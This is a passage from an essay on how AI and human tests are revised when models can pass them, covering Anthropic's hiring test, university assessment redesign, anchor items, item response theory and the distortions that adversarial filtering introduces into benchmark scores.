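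This support doesn't extend evenly to the rest of the exam. Other questions involve translating a Palmyrene inscription or counting the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird. A rise from 8% to 47% could come mostly from mathematics, with little change in classics or ecology.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, did not require that a model had failed a task. Kelly and colleagues chose 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. One criterion, which directed attention to weaknesses, was that a leading model's failure would be surprising. The five best models scored 96% to 98%, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related tasks. Scoring for consistency therefore allowed simple tasks to separate these models without the examiners having to discard tasks the models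 could do.

Outside evidence shows a smaller improvement than the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. This is a clear improvement in a related skill, since both tests require a model to act, watch what happens and adjust. But points on the two tests aren't comparable, because a model scores almost nothing on an ARC-AGI-3 game until it understands how the game works, and then it can get nearly everything. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win, but it found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

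Practical work is a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including Astra's successor, tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. ARC Prize had also said that near-perfect play would not amount to human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

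None of these records cleanly separates ability from preparation and test conditions, but some of the missing comparisons would be easy to make. HLE's organisers hold private questions that developers have not seen. If a model did much worse on those than on the public ones, that would point to preparation. The private questions went through a similar selection, though, so they would not show what the exam leaves out. For ARC-AGI-3, running Opus 4.6 in the set-up that gave Astra 99.9% would show how much of the rise since March came from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning.

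## Case reports: tests of people rewritten because AI could pass them

Employers and universities also rewrite tests after seeing an AI pass them, but they want to measure a person's skill. They do not publish the AI's result as a measure of the AI, so a low score caused by the choice of tasks misleads nobody about what the AI can do.

The AI matters here because candidates can hand in its work. Suppose an engineering test counts the clock cycles a program takes, so lower is better. Three candidates working alone would reach 2,600, 2,000 and 1,700. If an AI reaches 1,790 and everyone may submit its solution, the first two candidates tie. Once a newer AI reaches 1,579, all three tie. If the examiner switches to tasks the AI can't do, the differences between candidates become visible again. That is a good reason for adversarial revision, as long as people who are better at the job also do better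 on the new tasks.

### A hiring test at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has had this problem with its own models. Tristan Hume, a lead on its performance engineering team, describes it in Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). In late 2023 the company was buying AI chips faster than it could hire people to write efficient programs for them, and more people applied than it could interview. Hume spent two weeks writing a take-home test for candidates.

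Candidates received a program for a simulated chip and had four hours to make it run in fewer cycles. The program traced paths through tree-shaped data, one step at a time. Candidates could speed it up by dividing the work among processor cores, applying one instruction to many numbers at once, or packing several instructions into a cycle. The first version also contained a bug for them to find.

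Hume wanted the task to resemble the job and to be enjoyable. He also wanted it to give candidates many chances to show skill, so that a score did not depend on one insight, and to have enough depth that even strong candidates would not finish everything. He avoided deep learning because good engineers could learn it later. Candidates could use AI tools, as they would at work.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the best engineers came straight from university. This is unusually direct evidence that the test was valid because it concerns job performance, although Anthropic could observe only the people it hired.

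By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result from the four-hour test. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 there. He added features to the simulated chip, removed the part about multiple cores, which Claude had already solved, and cut the time to two hours, mainly to make scheduling easier.

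Version 2 gave more weight to clever optimisations and less to debugging and writing a lot of code. But debugging remained a large part of the job. Hume reports that his engineers now mostly do difficult debugging, design systems and check that systems are correct.

The test remained useful for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour, but stopped at what looked like a limit on memory speed, where most people also stop. After Hume told it how low the cycle count could go, it found a way past that limit. By the end of two hours, it had matched the best human result for that amount of time, set by a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4. A more rigorous trial confirmed that the model could beat people within two hours.

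### Giving up realism

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude does alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours reading the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead, so a candidate's best strategy might be to watch it work.

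Hume next tried to base the test on a harder problem from his own work, which involved rearranging data on a chip without causing memory accesses to collide. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by reorganising the whole computation. When Hume ruled out that approach, Claude fell short of the best solution, but it solved the problem once he gave it a longer budget for reasoning. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with such collisions, and Hume thinks Claude's training data contained plenty of relevant material.

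The version Hume settled on uses puzzles inspired by Zachtronics' programming games. Candidates write the shortest program they can in a tiny, awkward instruction set. In one Zachtronics game, a chip holds only about ten instructions and has one or two places to store a number, so a player may have to record information in the choice of which instruction runs next. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle. Hume then wrote more, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well checked that people could still outperform Claude. ARC-AGI's human testing is a similar safeguard. Hume left out debugging tools because deciding whether to build one is part of the test.

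Hume regrets losing the realism and varied depth of the original, but he suspects that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". He defends the puzzles as a simulation of novel work. Early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of his most capable colleagues has outscored every candidate so far. He also thinks that using several separate puzzles may make scores depend less on luck.

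These are good signs, but Hume gives no correlation or number of candidates. Past work is also a weaker check than performance after hiring, which he had for the first version. People who enjoy this kind of game may also have an advantage that has little to do with the job.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, but does not appear to have published any later model's result on the puzzles. Claude beat two versions and one draft of the test within about a year, so Opus 4.5's failure is weak evidence that the test still works.

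In October, another Anthropic manager stopped giving candidates coding interviews, a similar kind of test, for a different reason (Rieseberg 2026, *Hunger beats tenure*). Claude is now better than people at the small challenges he used to set, and he finds that his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of how well they do on such challenges. A supervised interview could still show who codes best unaided, but he thinks that skill no longer predicts success on his teams. In the earlier terms, its inference weight has fallen, and rewriting the questions would not restore it. This is one manager's impression, and he gives no figures.

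### Validity before cheating

Universities have less freedom to drop a skill from the test, because a degree certifies that the student has it. In *Four Years of GenAI*, a 2026 survey of educators and industry, only 7% of the educators had not changed their assessments in response to generative AI and did not plan to, while another 14% were still considering changes. Only 30% were confident that they could reliably detect AI-written code often or always.

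In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue that universities should worry less about whether students break rules and more about whether the submitted work represents what they can do. If someone else writes a student's essay, the marker gives it no credit because it is not evidence of the student's ability, whether or not the university also punishes the student. An AI ban that nobody can enforce makes matters worse, because markers then interpret the work as if everyone had obeyed.

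Measures against cheating can also reduce validity. Software that monitors students at home may exclude some of them. An AI detector can give markers false confidence in the essays it doesn't flag, and a ban on discussing work discourages students from seeking feedback. Dawson and colleagues would therefore weigh a realistic take-home task that is open to misuse against a secure multiple-choice exam that measures less of what matters. Their article is conceptual and does not measure how much each choice raises or lowers validity, but it supplies the right standard for AI-resistant questions, which are useful only if they make students' marks better evidence of what students can do.

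### Rewriting questions until a model fails

Some evidence suggests that grades rise when instructors don't change their courses in response to AI. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) found that 13 of 15 instructors had made such changes. After language models became available, average grades rose by 0.25 grade points in courses taught by the two who had not, and by 0.01 in the others. Two instructors are too few to rule out other causes. The stable grades in the other courses also don't prove that the new assignments worked, because help from AI could have offset the effect of harder questions.

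The usual remedy is for instructors to run an existing question through a language model and then revise it, as in Ohio State University's *AI-Resistant Assessment Design Worksheet* (2026).

Soobedar de Villeneuve (2025), in *Online Maths for Social Science Assessment Design*, followed a similar procedure at King's College London and reported results for both the AI and the students. She put questions from three unsupervised online tests into ChatGPT-3.5, rewrote those it answered correctly, and repeated the process to make them harder for it. The three tests grew from 66 questions to 89, and the number ChatGPT got wrong rose from 18 to 69. More than 200 students took the tests each year.

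| Test | ChatGPT wrong, before | ChatGPT wrong, after | Student average, 2022–23 | Student average, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29% | 84% | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| Second | 21% | 76% | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Third | 38% | 71% | 77.8 | 72.2 |

Average marks rose on two of the three tests, although the paper describes a fall on all three and treats it as a sign that the redesign worked. The marks also came from different year groups, and teachers had given the second group extra help with the new kinds of question. If many students had been copying from ChatGPT, the redesign should have lowered their marks. The rises could mean that few had been copying or that the extra help worked, but the averages aren't enough to tell which.

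The rewritten questions also measure different things. One had asked for the range of a set of numbers, the gap between the largest and the smallest. The new version left out a number, and students had to recognise that they couldn't find the range. That tests whether they understand the range, but no longer whether they can calculate it. Another question relied on a graph because ChatGPT couldn't read images. By October 2024 ChatGPT could read them, and it solved the problem.

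Five students took part in a discussion afterwards. Most found the third test much harder, and some found it confusing or unrelated to what they had studied. All five wanted tests to be held on campus. One described students gathering in groups to solve the questions, which rewriting the test to make it harder for ChatGPT would not prevent.

Klein and Malik (2026) compared three unsupervised online exam sessions with three supervised ones, involving more than 600 students. Online grades were unusually high and completion times very short, which the researchers attribute to AI use. More complex phrasing narrowed the gap between the two formats, possibly because AI helped less. But complex phrasing also tests reading, and a narrower gap doesn't show that the questions measured the subject as well as before.

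At the University of Bologna, Bonacorsi (2026), in *The Impact of Language Models on Academic Evaluation*, rejects linguistic tricks and tries to make questions demand more reasoning. One of his questions originally asked which practice gives the least biased estimate of a machine-learning model's performance. The new version describes someone who compares many models on the same data, picks the best and reports its score from that comparison. Students must work out that the score may be too high. This is probably a better test of understanding than the original, regardless of how well an AI does on it.

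His measure of resistance is less convincing. It multiplies three quantities: the drop in GPT-4's stated confidence, how consistently it picks the same option across ten rewordings, and a term that is higher when uncertainty among the options is moderate. None of these depends on whether the answer is right. On the new question, GPT-4's confidence fell from 94% to 73%, but it chose the same option in nine of ten versions. If that option was correct, a student could copy it and get the mark, yet the question counts as one of the most resistant. Bonacorsi reports no student results.

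### Supervision, conversation and permitted AI

Teachers can also keep the same questions and change the conditions. A supervised exam measures what students can do unaided, in a short time and under some stress. This format suits a course meant to teach a skill people need without AI, but it leaves out long projects and work that improves with feedback.

*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes a drawback of changing assessment in a university course on building software with machine learning. Research on teaching favours frequent, low-stakes tests with feedback, but AI can now do all of Kästner's assignments, which pushes him towards exams. He barely changed what he wants students to learn, and he allows AI for everything except written and oral exams.

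Kästner replaced written reflections with a 15-minute conversation between each student and a teaching assistant after every assignment. Students can prepare an answer with AI and memorise it, so the assistants ask follow-up questions. Quite a few students fail at first, but they can try again without losing marks. A conversation also measures how well someone speaks under pressure. He accepts this because explaining technical work is one of the course's goals. In a course without that goal, the same conversation would measure a skill that shouldn't affect the grade.

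If students may use AI, a test measures what they can do with its help instead of what they can do alone. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) illustrates this by redesigning a 500-word essay assignment on psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory. In one version, students receive an AI-written account, find its errors, check it against sources and improve it. This tests their judgement of AI output, but an AI can criticise the account too, so the paper also recommends an oral or supervised check. Another version keeps a written task and adds a short oral defence of the student's choices.

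*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) concludes that good results with AI may not reflect much understanding. In the study, students who experimented with the AI's output while working on programming problems made more progress than those who copied it and kept asking again. The researchers also found it hard to write problems that a model could not solve immediately, even though they wrote them from scratch.

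*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, describes a project in a course with 700 students. The instructor had noticed that models did badly when a problem combined two closely linked concerns, so he built the project around that weakness. Students had to break the problem into parts before giving any to an AI. He realised only when describing the project that he had been teaching students to break down problems. That is a useful skill, but an examiner should decide beforehand to test it, as with audit items. Another participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments are no longer possible. The report suggests aiming for tasks that stay difficult for students even when AI does part of the work.

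### A gap between people and AI

A few case reports can show that a kind of question is not AI-proof, because one model solving it is enough, but they can't show how often rewriting improves a test. Most come from people judging tests they designed themselves, and teachers whose rewrites went badly may be less likely to publish.

A better study would randomly assign students to the old or the new questions, with or without supervision, and check which marks best predict performance on a separate supervised task. Markers could grade AI answers alongside the students' without knowing which were which. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) mixed two AI answers with 134 students' answers to one take-home exam, and two more with 122 students' answers to another. The AI answers had a distinctive format, though, so a marker might have recognized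 them.

A rewritten test that works well for people may still measure AI poorly. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) proposes replacing letters in a question with characters that look the same but have different codes. Students see the same problem, but the model's software splits the altered text into unfamiliar pieces. A model that fails may still be able to solve the problem, and retyping the question with ordinary letters would remove the obstacle.

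Hume's puzzles, on which people did better than Claude, show a more substantial weakness, but he looked for problems far from anything in Claude's training. On version 2, which was closer to the job, the same model matched the best person after two hours. The comparison also depends on time. Opus 4.5 got down to 1,790 cycles in a casual session, 1,487 after 11.5 hours in an automated set-up and 1,363 after many hours in an improved one. When Hume published these results, the best human solution without a time limit was still well ahead of all three. None of these results alone is a fair summary of how well the model programs.

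## Keeping scores comparable when the items change

School examiners replace most of their questions every year and still report results on one scale. They link the versions, usually by repeating some questions, called anchor items, in both. Measuring progress requires such a link, though a scheme that pays teachers for their pupils' rank on a new test each year can do without one.

### What anchor items can separate

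Suppose last year's pupils averaged 60% on the questions unique to their version and 70% on the anchors. This year's pupils average 50% on their own new questions. Whether the test got harder or the pupils got weaker depends on how they did on the anchors:

| Anchors, last year | Anchors, this year | Explanation of the 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | The new questions are harder |
| 70% | 60% | The pupils are weaker |
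| 70% | 65% | About half of each |

Examiners use the same reasoning but make the adjustment on a scale of ability instead of in percentages, because ten points near the top of a test don't represent the same difference in ability as ten points in the middle.

Koretz and Béguin explain that using repeated questions, called anchors, to compare scores across years relies on two assumptions. Results on the anchors must represent ability in general, and the relationship between ability and those results must stay constant. Test preparation undermines both. Suppose the anchors leak, and this year's pupils, who are no more able than last year's, score 80% on them, up from 70%. They score 60% on new questions that are exactly as hard as the old ones. An examiner who trusts the anchors will credit these pupils with ten points of progress and conclude that the new questions are ten points harder than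 last year's. The whole scale then moves up by an unknown amount. If the examiner adds audit items to detect this inflation but uses the same anchors to estimate their difficulty, the items will seem harder than they are, which hides some of it.

Anchors for AI models are at least as exposed, since benchmark questions can stay online for years. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, using ten whole benchmarks as anchors. It fits those first, then holds their values fixed while placing the other benchmarks on the same scale. To check for contamination, it repeats the process with a new set of anchors. If the results disagreed, something would be wrong with at least one set, but agreement wouldn't rule out leaks in both.

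Adversarial revision makes anchors unreliable even if nothing leaks. In the earlier example of chance failures, an unchanged model went from 0% to 37.5% on the kept items when it took them again. An examiner who used those items as anchors, with the original answers as the baseline, would record the increase as progress.

AI examiners, unlike schools, can give the new version of a test to a model that took the old version and hasn't changed since. Any difference between its two scores, apart from noise, must come from the questions. The model should not have been used to choose those questions, and its developer must still offer it.

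### Why an adaptive test can choose items by the answers

Item response theory replaces the percentage score with an estimate of ability. In its two-parameter form, the chance that an examinee answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the examinee's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. If a is 1, an examinee whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. The Rasch model is the simpler version in which a is the same for every item.

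A computerised adaptive test uses this formula to choose questions. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes, the computer picks the most informative item for its current estimate of the examinee's ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and picks again. One model might pass half of a set of items with difficulty 0, while a second model passes half of a set with difficulty 2. Both score 50%, but their estimated abilities are 0 and 2. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) prefers such estimates to average scores because an average depends on which version of the test a model took.

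Like adversarial revision, this procedure uses the examinee's own answers to replace easy items with hard ones. It gives a sound estimate of ability because the choice of each item depends only on answers that stay on the record. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probability of each item choice, given the answers so far, and the probability of each answer, given the examinee's ability. Ability doesn't appear in the terms for the item choices, so they don't affect which ability fits the record best.

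An adversarial filter, by contrast, removes the items the model passed. Suppose a model of ability 0 takes 100 items of difficulty 0 and passes 50. The full record gives the right estimate. If the examiner keeps only the 50 failures, a lower ability always fits the record better, so there is no finite estimate.

Running the model again on the kept items solves that problem, provided the examiner already knows how difficult they are. In the example of chance failures, the model had a 0.9 chance on half the items and a 0.3 chance on the rest. If its ability is 0 and a is 1, those items have difficulties of about −2.2 and 0.85. By the formula, a model with that ability should score 60% on the full test and 37.5% on the kept items, so either score gives an estimated ability of 0, even though the second is lower.

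The examiner can know the difficulties only by calibrating the items beforehand on other examinees. If the failures that selected the items also go into the calibration, the items will look harder than they are. Strict filters can also leave items that every available model fails, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that such items have no finite difficulty estimate. A benchmark of such items can't be calibrated until better models arrive. Zheng and Yang also cite work that found the usual estimation methods can be unreliable with few models, and only a few developers make models near the frontier.

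Even with perfect calibration, the formula still assumes that the items measure one main ability. In the earlier example with four skills, model A passed 75% of the domain but would get only 47.5% on fresh items in the proportions of the filtered test. If the four skills are equally difficult for models in general, the formula would treat the items as interchangeable and estimate that A passes 47.5% of the domain. Running A again wouldn't correct this, because its weakness in the fourth skill is real and the test gives that skill too much weight.

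*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* shows how an examiner can move to harder items and keep scores on one scale. It measures models on the items that the strongest models of the previous half-year had not saturated, and holds each item's difficulty and discrimination fixed. This is much better than comparing raw scores on the harder items, but it assumes one ability per domain, and the fixed values come from all the models' answers, including those of the models it measures.

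### Items that favour one group of models

Examiners can check the assumption that a test measures a single ability by looking at each item for differential item functioning, which means that examinees of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering the item correctly. If an item with a discrimination of 1 is one unit harder for Llama models than for Qwen models, a Qwen model might have a 50% chance on it and an equally able Llama model only 27%.

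Two models can differ in this way even when their totals are nearly identical. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models descended from Llama 3. Their totals on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard differed by only seven correct answers, but one did better at putting adjectives in order and the other at a type of logical deduction. A revision that dropped either task could decide which model ranked higher.

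Li summarises a study that compared Llama and Qwen descendants with the same total scores. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items functioned very differently for the two families. The study predicted which family each question would favour from two of its features. On two of the benchmarks, selecting questions by these predictions turned a near-tie into a lead of 6 to 11 points for whichever family the selection favoured.

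Zheng and Yang found that these patterns are partly stable. They split the model owners into two halves and, for each half, listed the 20% of items with the largest differences between families. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items on one list were also on the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. But no family had an advantage on every benchmark, and when two language models labelled the questions by content, no broad category explained the differences. An examiner probably couldn't find such items just by reading them.

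A broad pool of models offers some protection. *RankLLM* (2026) estimates the difficulty of 35,550 questions from the failures of 30 models, giving more weight to failures by good models. It found 246 questions (0.69%) where one model family accounted for more than 90% of the estimated difficulty. Such extreme cases were rare, but a question can put a family at a clear disadvantage without that family accounting for nearly all the failures.

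Groups can also be generations of models. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a common impression that recent progress has shifted towards harder tasks. In data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, a rise in a single ability explained most of this pattern. Models had already reached the ceiling on the easy tasks, so only the hard ones left room for visible gains.

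A smaller effect remained in LiveCodeBench's programming problems. People had labelled each problem easy, medium or hard without using these models' results, which avoids circularity. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, then checked its results on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 beat the predictions by about 0.40 units, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. If an examiner had calibrated the hard problems on older models, newer ones would seem more able on a hard test than on an easy one. The estimate covers only competitive programming, and Meng and colleagues had to assume how sharply the hard problems separate stronger models from weaker ones, because they could not determine this from the data.

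Translation can also change an item's relative difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that an average of 48.3% of items across ten languages in MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, functioned differently from their English versions. A translated item may therefore be a poor anchor even though its content is the same.

These differences matter for adversarial revision because the filter is more likely to keep items that are harder for the adversary's model family than other items that are equally hard for models in general.

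### Merging many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. A model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

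Different benchmarks rarely share items, so they are linked through models that have been tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of this method, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method handles the ordinary addition of harder benchmarks well. If a new benchmark is harder for every model in proportion to that model's capability, the fit gives the benchmark a higher difficulty (D) and leaves the models' capability estimates unchanged.

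Adversarial revision makes a benchmark harder for the models used to filter its questions than for other models of the same capability. Suppose several models with a capability of 140 would have scored 50% on an unfiltered benchmark with a slope of 0.1. After an examiner filters the questions against them, they score 5%. If their scores set the difficulty, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises from 140 to about 169. Another model with a capability of 140 that was not used in the filtering scores 15%. On this benchmark alone, its estimated capability would be about 152, which is 12 points too high solely because it was not used in the filtering. That error is more than half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

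The index wouldn't give the newcomer all 12 points, because it combines many benchmarks. If the two models tied on nine other equally informative benchmarks, the lead would shrink to about one point. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so no model's place depends entirely on benchmarks it has barely begun to solve. But if many new benchmarks use the same few leading models as adversaries, the errors will be in the same direction and won't average out. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can also change the index values of older models whose own benchmark scores haven't changed.

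Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, and it is hard to locate the middle of the curve from such scores. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar parts would give it double the weight. Something similar could happen if an index included both a benchmark and its filtered "hard" subset, since the subset's questions would count twice.

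A single score describes the models fairly well but not completely. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between the ECI and another merged scale based on different benchmarks. The broad order therefore doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. Even with a correlation that high, scores could still be biased by a few points against models that examiners often use as adversaries, particularly if both scales include benchmarks filtered against those models.

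A single scale fails when people are placed on it alongside AI models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ordering of difficulty fits both groups. The researchers replaced the single scale with four abilities, but only 6% of the possible scores existed. Their statistical model settled on one set of abilities only after they added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Using several abilities is more realistic than using one, but there is barely enough data to estimate them.

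### Remedies for a filtered score

The most dependable remedy is to keep the rejected questions and test models on a random sample of them. Suppose an examiner filters 10,000 questions down to 1,000, and a new model scores 20% on those. The model also scores 92% on 300 questions drawn at random from the 9,000 rejected ones. Its estimated score on the whole pool is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 92 = 84.8%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. This method doesn't require a theory of difficulty or an assumption about how many abilities the questions measure. But the pool must represent the domain, and the answer keys must be right for both the kept and the rejected questions.

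The same arithmetic, which Li sets out for benchmarks that leave out whole questions, shows that a model can lead on the hard set and still be behind on the whole pool. A 4-point lead on the 1,000 hard questions is outweighed if the model trails by more than 0.44 points on the other 9,000. A sample of 300 can't detect so small a difference, so it can correct a misleading score more easily than it can rank two models with similar scores.

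Access to the original questions has already proved useful, as in Li's study of which questions MMLU-Pro kept. Comparing a subset with the full set can also show whether the selection changed the ranking of models more than random selection would. SWE-bench Lite's designers chose its tasks by scope, not by models' results. Only 4 of 276 pairs of models changed order between the subset and the full set, well within the range for random subsets.

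Li also recommends that examiners name the models they filtered with and those models' families, state the exact filtering rule, and publish each model's result on every item. Anyone comparing models should report the filtering models separately and say whether the scored answers are the same ones that decided which items to keep. If they are, we know the direction of the own-vote penalty. These rules take little effort to follow, but they only disclose the distortion and don't correct it. The penalty varied too much among MMLU-Pro's filtering models for a standard adjustment to correct their scores.

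Examiners can remove a model's influence over its own questions by choosing items with some developers' models and scoring only other developers' models, as Zheng and Yang did. Li points out that one developer's model may be related to another's, so part of the penalty could remain. If examiners use OpenAI's models to choose questions for Anthropic's, and vice versa, the two developers' models take different tests, and the examiners need anchors to compare the scores. The method works better when a benchmark uses older or smaller developers' models as the filter and scores only the leading ones, although such a filter will leave in more questions that the leading models find easy. Choosing items with a panel of models from many families is simpler. In Li's experiment, this reduced the disadvantage to any one family, but Li did not test whether it produced a better ranking.

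Human baselines help because an item's difficulty for people doesn't change when a better model appears. But the same people, or comparable groups, have to answer both the kept and the rejected items, and existing baselines seldom meet that condition. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most of the data on ordinary people come from tests that people find easy, while experts mostly took the hard ones. Even a good baseline can't link versions exactly, because an item that is hard for people may be easy for models.

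An examiner who has a measure of item difficulty can report accuracy at each level instead of one average. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) gives an example in which a small image classifier scored 77% on an original dataset and 69% on a version with more hard pictures. The paper's method treats each average as a weighted sum, Σ p(h)R(h), where p(h) is the share of items at difficulty h and R(h) is the accuracy on them. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right. It would score 80% on an original test in which 80% of the items were easy, and 65% on a revised test with equal numbers of each. Anyone who knows the two accuracies and the original proportions can calculate the original 80%.

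The correction works only if the items at each level of the revised test are a fair sample of the original items at that level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues met this condition by taking the hardest pictures from a held-out part of the original data and combining them with random or easy ones. They report that the correction worked in their experiments with image classifiers. It would not work for questions that people wrote to defeat a model, because those need not resemble the original hard questions. It would also fail for an adversary model if the test kept only the items that model failed, because even the remaining easy items would be ones it had got wrong. And if a filter removes every easy item, the sum has no accuracy figure for that level.

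The curves can also show drops in accuracy that an average can hide. When developers train models on the harder data, accuracy may rise on hard items but fall on easy ones. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues found such drops, especially when few easy examples remained.

### Checking a revised test against others

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) show in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* how to check whether a test agrees with others of the same ability. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was supposed to measure. For a suspect benchmark, they calculated its average rank correlation with benchmarks of another ability, then subtracted its average rank correlation with the other benchmarks in its own group. A positive result suggests that the benchmark was grouped under the wrong ability.

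BBQ, a test of social bias, failed the check because its accuracy score agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

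Desai and colleagues have published their data, so an examiner could run some of the same 53 models on the old and revised versions of a test and see how well each version's scores agree with those on the existing benchmarks. If the average correlation with other mathematics tests fell from 0.8 for the old version to 0.5 for the revised one, the revision may have changed what the test measures. Noise could also cause the fall if most models score near zero on the revised test, so the examiner should first check that repeated runs give similar rankings. The examiner should also leave out any models used in the filtering, or analyse them separately.

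The check is better at finding a badly mislabelled test than a modest change in emphasis. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests, so the method could miss a revision that turned one kind of test into the other. Benchmarks that used a language model to mark free-form answers also tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure, so an examiner who changes the questions and the marking method together won't be able to tell which change altered the rankings.

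### Weighting items that developers can tune to

The methods so far use a benchmark to measure models, but developers also use it as a target. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask how much each item should count if developers will respond to the weights. They adapt an economic model in which an employer sets bonuses for a worker with several tasks.

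In the simplest case, there is one item with weight v. The developer works harder on it as v rises, and the expected improvement is xv, where x is larger if improvement is cheap. Society gains w for each unit of improvement, so the benefit is wxv. The effort costs ½xv². Results also vary by chance, with variance s, and a developer who dislikes risk, to a degree r, bears a further cost of ½rsv². The weight that gives the largest benefit after these costs is

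v = xw / (x + rs)

If w, r and s are all 1, an item with x = 4 should have a weight of 0.8 and one with x = 0.25 a weight of 0.2. Noise lowers the weight because it makes effort less likely to be rewarded.

An item doesn't deserve a high weight just because developers can easily improve their scores on it. The formula never gives an item more weight than its value w. If tuning to a familiar format raises the score but produces nothing useful, w is zero and so is the weight, however easy the tuning is. But w, which resembles the inference weight in Koretz's framework, is hard to measure. Haupt and colleagues used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or assist with, and they acknowledge that this leaves out consumers, scientists and safety.

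Their results suggest caution about adversarially built items. When researchers trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, scores varied most on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, three benchmarks whose designers had selected items against earlier systems. The formula gives less weight to noisier scores. But the models had only 410 million parameters and may have been guessing at many of these items, so the same items could be much less noisy for a current model.

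The weights that best direct developers' work can also differ from those that best measure ability. A benchmark meant to encourage progress can reasonably drop an item that every leading model passes, because developers have nothing left to improve on it. But a test of mastery still needs such items, as Popham's criticism of school tests implied.
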